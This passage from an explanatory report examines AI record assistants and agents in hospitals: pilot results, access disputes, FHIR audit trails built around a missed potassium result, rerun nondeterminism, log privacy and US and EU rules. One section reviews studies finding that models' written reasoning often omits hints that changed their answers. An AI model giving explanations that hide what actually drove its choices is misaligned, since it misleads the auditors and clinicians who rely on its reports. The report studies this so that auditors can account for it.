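Omissions seem to be common. In another Stanford pilot, 11 physicians received AI-written drafts of discharge summaries and gave feedback on 100 of them. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented information in 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. At Saint-Luc, omission was the most common reason physicians gave for a negative rating.

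Ratings from users can't replace such reviews. Few people give them, and those who do may not be typical. At Saint-Luc, feedback became less frequent after the pilot, when the assistant was no longer new. Users are also unlikely to give a bad rating to a failure they don't notice.

Estimates of time saved have a similar weakness. Shah and colleagues value ChatEHR's chat interface at about $2.2 million a year, assuming each query saves a doctor ten minutes. Physicians in the discharge-summary pilot also felt they saved more than ten minutes each time, but the savings appeared smaller in logs from the record system. Duke's trial measured a saving of 3.6 minutes per task. At that rate, the ChatEHR estimate would be about $800,000 a year, although Gao and colleagues expect larger savings on longer tasks.

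### Who may connect an agent, and who pays

Outside developers and hospital customers have complained that they struggle to get access to Epic's system or help connecting to it. Deans describes a conference session in November 2026 at which a reporter put these complaints to Epic's executives. Seth Howard, who leads research and development, replied that patients and health systems decide which apps connect to their information, and that "we can't be the gatekeepers of every application."

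Some evidence supports Epic's position. Epic says more than 3,700 apps are connected to its software, and it pointed out that OpenAI had built its connection with freely available FHIR interfaces. But permission to connect does not guarantee that an agent can do the work. Brendan Keeler of the consulting firm HTD Health argued that "MCP is just an API", so it offers only the functions the record system makes available.

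Keeler added that software that operates the screen can sometimes reach more of the system. Howard considers direct connections faster and cheaper where they exist. But if Epic leaves important functions out of its incoming connections, developers may turn to screen agents, which hospitals find harder to control.

Deans also describes a debate about who should pay as traffic rises. Agents can add a lot of traffic because a single long task can take dozens of tool calls. At Stanford, the language model behind the chat interface costs only about $1,500 a month, or $0.16 per query, but for complex patients, over 95% of the response time goes into assembling the record. The load on the record system could therefore matter more than the price of the model, and the hospital, the record company and the agent's developer each have a reason to want someone else to pay for it.

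Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects patients to send their own agents to book appointments. He thinks health systems can either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

Hospitals may find it difficult to block agents that act for patients. US rules require healthcare providers to offer APIs that give patients access to their records, and LLMonFHIR used such a connection. Booking is different because it changes the hospital's schedule, but an agent that uses a patient's login and clicks through the website could look much like the patient. A booking tool that checks the patient's identity and limits how many appointments one person can hold would give the hospital more control than a ban it can't enforce.

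### What hospital studies add to sandbox tests

In hospital studies, staff often asked assistants for summaries. These made up about 30% of queries at Stanford and 29.5% of conversations in the Saint-Luc pilot, and 54% of queries to Scout were for a summary or a broad review of the chart. Only 9% of queries to Scout involved clinical reasoning or decision support. None of these three assistants is designed to change the record, which half of MedAgentBench's tasks require, so the hospital studies provide no evidence about how often an agent places a wrong order.

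Duke's trial also measured how well a person and an agent work together, which the sandbox benchmarks do not measure. Its participants knew they were in a study and had been told to verify the output. Nobody has reported how often Scout's users open the linked sources in routine work.

The largest gap is in the denominators for an error rate. Even the number of uses can be unclear. Shah and colleagues report 23,000 sessions in ChatEHR's first three months, but elsewhere they count 16,427 conversations with 23,633 answers over nearly the same period. For an agent such as Scout, a hospital would also need to know how many tool calls the agent made, how many returned nothing and how many of those empty results were wrong.

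Too few outputs have had a full review to reveal rare errors. Gao and colleagues found no claim that lacked any related content in the chart, but they checked only five outputs by hand. By the formula for tests without failures, up to 45% of outputs could still contain such a claim:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

None of the three studies reports how often an assistant's mistake affected a patient's care. Saint-Luc's project team reviews reported problems every month, but the published results include only feedback from the pilot. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved because they wanted to study whether staff would use the assistant.

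The closest thing to a patient outcome comes from one of Stanford's automated screens, which runs a fixed prompt over many charts to find patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians gave 81% of its results positive feedback, and 20% of the patients whose suitability they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice care. There was no comparison group, so these figures don't show whether the screen led to more or earlier referrals.

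Ergo Visit could provide better evidence about orders, because a clinician decides what to do with every draft. A hospital could count how many drafts clinicians sign unchanged, edit or delete, and how many orders they add themselves. A second clinician would also have to check a random sample of the drafts signed unchanged against the chart, because the first clinician may have missed an error.

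## Audit trails for agents that touch patient records

When a hospital suspects that an agent has made a mistake, it must work out what happened from stored data. An auditor needs to know who asked for the work, which software acted and on whose authority, what it read, what it changed and why. Hospital record systems have long kept access logs, but their designers assumed that a person would read the screen. With an agent, a model reads the data first, and the record server can log only the requests it receives.

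The agent's application can store the rest in a trajectory log, which records the agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and answers in order. Developers can easily leave out details needed to settle a dispute.

### A missing potassium result

Suppose a doctor asks an agent at 10:15 a.m. for patient 23's potassium level from the last 24 hours, and the agent replies "no potassium result found". The doctor concludes that nobody has measured it and prescribes spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium. That afternoon, a colleague finds a result from a sample taken at 6 a.m. that day. It was 5.9, which was already too high.

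Many questions about a record truly have an empty answer, so the reply is not suspicious in itself. It could have at least nine explanations:

| Possible cause | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The result was not in the record yet | The time of the search and the time the result arrived |
| The agent used the wrong code | The exact code and its coding system |
| The time window was wrong | The date filter, including the time zone |
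| The agent searched another patient's record | The patient number in the call and the chart the doctor had open |
| The result was on a later page | The page limit, the number of results returned and the total |
| The server ignored a filter | The filters that the server applied |
| The access token did not cover the result | The token's permissions |
| The model overlooked the result | The full reply that the model received |
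| The model never searched | A complete list of tool calls |

A useful log entry for the search might look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "a41c",
  "step": 3,
  "time": "2023-11-13T10:15:08Z",
  "user": "Practitioner/118",
  "model": "example-model-2023-10-01",
  "prompt_version": "41",
  "tool": "fhir_observation_search",
  "tool_version": "2.3",
  "patient": "23",
  "code": "2823-3",
  "code_system": "LOINC",
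  "date": "ge2023-11-12T10:15:00Z",
  "page_limit": 200,
  "filters_applied": ["patient", "code", "date"],
  "http_status": 200,
  "total": 0,
  "returned": 0,
  "next_page": false
}
```

The auditor repeats the search and again gets nothing. She then removes the LOINC code and requests every laboratory result from the same 24 hours. The server returns the 5.9, which the hospital had filed under its local code, K. If the result entered the record at 7:10 a.m., the agent missed it because it searched under the LOINC code. If the laboratory filed it at 10:40, the agent's answer was correct at the time.

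An auditor can't distinguish these two cases by the time of the sample. FHIR servers record when they last updated each resource, but a later correction changes that time, so the auditor needs the first version of the result.

An ignored filter usually produces too many results, but it can also lead an agent to report wrongly that a patient has no such result. If a server ignores the code and returns only the first 200 of a patient's 900 laboratory results, an agent searching those 200 for potassium may not find it. HL7 requires servers to list the filters they used in a part of the reply called the self link, and requires applications to check it. The self link would not have exposed the mistake with patient 23, because the server did apply the code.

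An application can ask a server to return an error rather than ignore a filter it doesn't support by adding `Prefer: handling=strict` to its request, but servers do not have to comply. In FHIR Chat's *When an invalid query parameter variable is attempted* (2020), the developer Chris Moesel called it dangerous for healthcare servers to ignore filters they don't support. Elation Health tells developers that its FHIR server returns an error for unrecognized filters, and in the next paragraph that it ignores them by default. Because documentation doesn't always settle what a server will do, the log has to contain what the server returned.

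The versions of the model, prompt and tools matter because small wording changes can affect which tool a model calls. If the hospital edited a tool description the week before, the auditor can check whether similar errors began then. The agent could also have helped the doctor at the time by answering "no result under LOINC code 2823-3 since 10:15 yesterday". A doctor who knew that the hospital used local codes might have looked again.

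### What AuditEvent and Provenance record

FHIR has two resource types for audit trails. An AuditEvent records an event, such as a login, a search or a new prescription. A Provenance resource describes how an entry in the record came about. In both, "agent" means any person, organization or program that took part, so the word covers the doctor as well as the AI system.

HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* describes the Release 5 version. Shortened, an AuditEvent for the potassium search could look like this:

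```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "code": { "coding": [{ "code": "search" }] },
  "action": "E",
  "recorded": "2023-11-13T10:15:08Z",
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/23" },
  "agent": [
    { "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/118" }, "requestor": true },
    { "who": { "reference": "Device/record-agent" }, "requestor": false }
  ],
  "source": { "observer": { "reference": "Device/fhir-server" } },
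  "entity": [{ "query": "R0VUIC9PYnNlcnZh..." }]
}
```

The `E` stands for "execute", HL7's action code for searches. The `query` element holds the request in base64, an encoding that represents any data as plain characters. HL7 wants the entire request recorded unaltered so that auditors can spot misbehaving software. But a request's header normally includes the access token, so anyone who read the log before the token expired might be able to use the token.

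If the agent then wrote a prescription, its application could create a Provenance resource. HL7's *Resource Provenance* includes an `onBehalfOf` element for the person or organization that delegated the work. The table shows where an auditor would look for each answer.

| Question | AuditEvent | Provenance | Trajectory log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The agent marked as `requestor` | `onBehalfOf` | The user and the request |
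| Which software acted? | An agent of type Device | An agent of type Device | Versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| On whose authority? | `policy` and `authorization` | `onBehalfOf` and `authorization` | The token's permissions |
| What did it read? | The query or the resource | The sources it used for the entry | Every tool reply |
| What did it change? | The action and the resource | The version it created or changed | Every write call |
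| Why? | A general purpose, such as treatment | A general purpose | The model's stated reasoning |

The server that answers a request often writes the AuditEvent, while the application that makes a change writes the Provenance. The server's AuditEvent is therefore a check on the agent's application, whose Provenance is its own account of the change. HL7 also wants applications to write AuditEvents, and regards missing or conflicting entries as a possible sign of a security problem.

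Provenance and AuditEvent suit agents poorly in three ways. The most serious is that neither records the sentence that misled the doctor. The answer "No potassium result found" did not create or change anything in the patient's record, so it has no Provenance, and the AuditEvent covers only the search behind it. If the application did not store the answer, the hospital would have to rely on the doctor's memory of it.

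AuditEvent also has no dedicated field for the number of results. HL7 advises against storing the results themselves, to avoid duplicating health data, and points out that an auditor can repeat the search. But the record may have changed, so a repeated search may not return what the agent saw. In Release 5, a hospital could store the number of results in an optional `detail` element.

A task with 27 tool calls produces at least 27 AuditEvents if the server logs each call, and the auditor has to identify which ones belong together. In FHIR Release 5, an AuditEvent has a `basedOn` element that can point to a Task resource, so a hospital could create one Task for each agent run and link every AuditEvent to it. Release 4 lacks this element, so the application would need another way to attach the run's identifier.

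The ballot draft of Release 6 adds a free-text `why` element to Provenance, as HL7's *Resource Provenance* shows. In the same draft, HL7 describes AuditEvent as a supplement to other audit logs, not a replacement. A hospital that follows the standard will therefore still need a trajectory log.

### Labels for entries made with AI

HL7 is also preparing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, to marking data that AI has produced or altered. The current draft requires every such resource to carry the security label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). HL7 made the label mandatory after balloting an earlier version. Comments in the developers' online chat were almost all in favor, according to Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026).

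Any program can check the label without a second query. The label shows that AI contributed to some part of the resource, but not how much or whether a person reviewed the result. Another label can mark individual fields, such as the conclusion of a diagnostic report.

Provenance, which is optional, holds more detail. It can identify the AI system and its version, and link to the prompt and to a model card, which describes the model and its training. The guide's full example lists an AI system as the author of a care plan and a clinician as the verifier. HL7's *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results* covers laboratory results that an AI system extracted from a PDF. An auditor who doubted one of these results, such as a potassium value, would know to check the PDF.

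HL7 warns that AI may have been involved even when Provenance is missing. The label can also miss AI's involvement. In the potassium case, the agent's mistake led the doctor to order spironolactone, but she wrote the order herself after reading the agent's answer. The order would probably carry no label, because AI neither produced nor altered it.

HL7 Austria's draft *Resource Profile* (July 2026) adapts AuditEvent to record when an AI system runs. The guide also has profiles for the AI system, its model card and its prompt, but these don't replace a list of tool calls.

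### Agents that use a clinician's login

If an agent operates the record system in a browser where a doctor is logged in, the hospital's access log records everything as the doctor's actions. It might show that she opened 40 charts in ten minutes and signed three orders, but not which orders she entered herself. Privacy officers look for unusual access to catch staff who read charts without a good reason. They might wrongly suspect her, or get used to such patterns and miss a real intruder.

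The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires organizations to give each user a unique name or number for tracking (text reproduced by KFMC). The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access, a definition that doesn't clearly include software. Giving the agent its own identity would serve the rule's purpose either way.

A server can log both the application and the doctor behind a request more easily with a record API than with a browser, because an application using the API normally identifies itself when it requests an access token. But if all staff share one agent account and the log names only that account, the hospital can't tell who made a request. In a 2020 US guide, HL7 requires Provenance to name the organization that a device represents. This identifies the responsible hospital, but an investigation also needs the doctor's name.

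When an agent works through a list of patients overnight, no doctor makes the individual requests. The agent's authority comes from whoever approved the job, and an AuditEvent can point to that approval in its `policy` element. When a clinician confirms an agent's order, the log should name the agent as the author and the clinician as the approver, and include what the confirmation screen showed.

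### What a trajectory log cannot show

Even a complete trajectory log leaves out results that the agent never fetched. A reviewer also can't tell from the log whether a doctor prescribed a drug because of the agent's answer or for another reason. The most tempting mistake is to treat the model's explanation of its choice as the cause of that choice.

Researchers have tested such explanations by adding something to the prompt that sways the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

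Models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models are much older than those in use in December 2026.

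The evaluation group METR found that models' written reasoning was more reliable on harder problems in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was too complicated to use without written working, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. Choosing between two search tools takes little working, so the explanation for that choice is probably less reliable. None of these experiments involved record tools, however. The log also may not contain the full reasoning, because OpenAI and Anthropic have provided only summaries of it for many of their models.

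An auditor can learn more about why an agent chose a tool by changing one thing and rerunning the task than by reading the agent's stated reasoning. If she suspects that a sentence in a tool description caused the wrong choice, she can remove it and count how often the choice changes over repeated runs. The stated reasoning still helps her decide which sentence to test first.

### Running a logged task again

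A second run with the same model, prompt and record may end differently, because most applications let the model pick each token partly at random. Developers can often set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token, but even this does not guarantee the same answer.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the same prompt 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a version of Qwen3-235B, the model Saint-Luc runs for its record assistant. They got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

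This happened because servers process several requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can change the last digits of the total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks. When the researchers kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation took about 60% longer in their speed test.

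A single different token can change the laboratory code an agent uses, which may change every later step. A hospital that runs its own model could adopt the fixed order and keep the old model files. A hospital that uses a hosted model depends on the provider, which may retire the model. In October 2025, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best model in the original MedAgentBench trial.

Rerunning the agent for an audit also requires the patient record as it was at the time of the original run. An auditor can feed the logged tool replies to the model, but this works only until the model makes a call that is not in the log. A sandbox with a copy of the record from that time avoids this problem.

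Repeated runs can then show how often the agent makes the mistake. If it uses the wrong potassium code in 18 of 20 runs, the hospital has a systematic fault to fix. If it never uses the wrong code in 20 runs, its error rate could still be as high as 14% by the formula for tests without failures, so a successful rerun is no evidence that the log is wrong.

### Patient data in the logs

A trajectory log that contains every tool reply is a second copy of large parts of the patient record. Frew and colleagues measured roughly 630,000 tokens per question for retrieved records, which is 2.5 megabytes of text at about four characters per token, although some of it may be the same text sent to the model again. Storage is cheap, so the main concern is privacy. Anyone who gained access to the log could read the data without opening a chart.

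Logs are sensitive even without the replies. A search for an HIV test reveals something about a patient whatever the result. In its Release 6 draft, HL7 recommends tightly controlling access to AuditEvents, and in its AI guide it calls for similar protection for stored prompts.

A hospital can reduce the copying by storing each resource's identifier and version number in place of its contents, along with a hash of the full reply. An auditor could later fetch the same versions, rebuild the reply and confirm that its hash matches. This works only if the server keeps old versions, and HL7 does not require every system to do so. If the server discards them, the hospital could keep full replies for a limited time and restrict access to them.

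"No result found" replies are an exception, because they contain almost no patient data beyond the query. There is little reason not to keep them in full, and they are the replies an auditor most needs.

### US rules

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to healthcare providers and to the companies that handle patient data for them. The official text on govinfo requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, and another part of the rule requires regular reviews of such records. The audit clause does not specify a format or retention period, or mention AI. A log of searches and changes might therefore satisfy it even without the model's answers, but such a log would be of little help in the potassium case.

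The US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but has removed the final version from its current agenda. The rule is delayed until at least July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that supports medical decisions from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. When an agent answers "no potassium result found", that basis includes the code and dates it searched, so showing them would help meet the condition. However, the section does not require anyone to keep logs.

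A 2024 rule on certified record systems, known as HTI-1, required developers to disclose to users 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as the data used in training. In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed dropping this requirement. These disclosures describe a tool in general and would not show what it did for a particular patient.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more specific logging duties, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12, as quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26(6) requires organizations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

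These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force.

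The date that applies to a hospital agent depends on what the agent does. Annex III includes systems that triage emergency patients, so an agent that does this would fall under the 2027 date. The 2024 Act treated medical devices that need outside certification as regulated products, the group with the 2028 date. An assistant that only finds and summarizes results may belong to neither group, in which case Article 12 would not apply to it.

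Hospitals have a practical reason to start keeping logs earlier. The software vendor Grepture points out that a company can write missing paperwork later but can't recreate logs it never kept. Six months may also be too short a time to keep them in medicine. If an agent overlooks a suspicious scan report, the patient and her doctor may not find out until a year later, and by then the hospital may have deleted the only record of what the agent searched for.
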